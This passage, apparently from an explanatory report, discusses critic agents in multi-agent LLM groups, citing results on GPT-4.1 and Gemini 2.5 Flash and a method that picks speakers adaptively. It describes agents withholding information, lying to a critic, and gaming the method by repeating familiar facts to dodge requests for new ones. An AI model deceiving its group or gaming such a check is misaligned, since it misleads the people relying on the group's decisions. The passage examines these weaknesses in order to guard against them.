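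An appointed critic can question claims that the other agents would let pass. Li and colleagues tested groups of four agents, telling anywhere from none to all of them to dissent. One critic raised the accuracy of GPT-4.1 groups from 23% to 49%, and using more than one helped less. But one critic lowered the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash groups from 89% to 31%. Anyone adding a critic would therefore have to test it with their own models first, and the effect could change with the next model version.

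Calling on a critic only when needed might avoid some of this damage. Babu and colleagues designed a method that tracks the discussion and chooses which agent speaks next and what to ask it. When the group is confident but has heard little new evidence, one version prompts the agent that disagrees most for a challenge. If messages become repetitive, it prompts the agent that has spoken least for a new fact. Babu and colleagues report better decisions across 12 models than with fixed turns or free discussion. But the method assumes that agents will answer honestly. An agent can avoid being prompted for new facts by talking constantly about familiar ones, and none of the six measures that guide the method tracks whether a new fact is true.

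Direct questions would make hiding information riskier. Agent 1 can stay silent about the garage closures without lying, but if a critic asks whether it knows anything that counts against car A, it has to disclose d, refuse to answer or lie. If the group keeps the agents' files, it can later compare the answer with what the agent knew.
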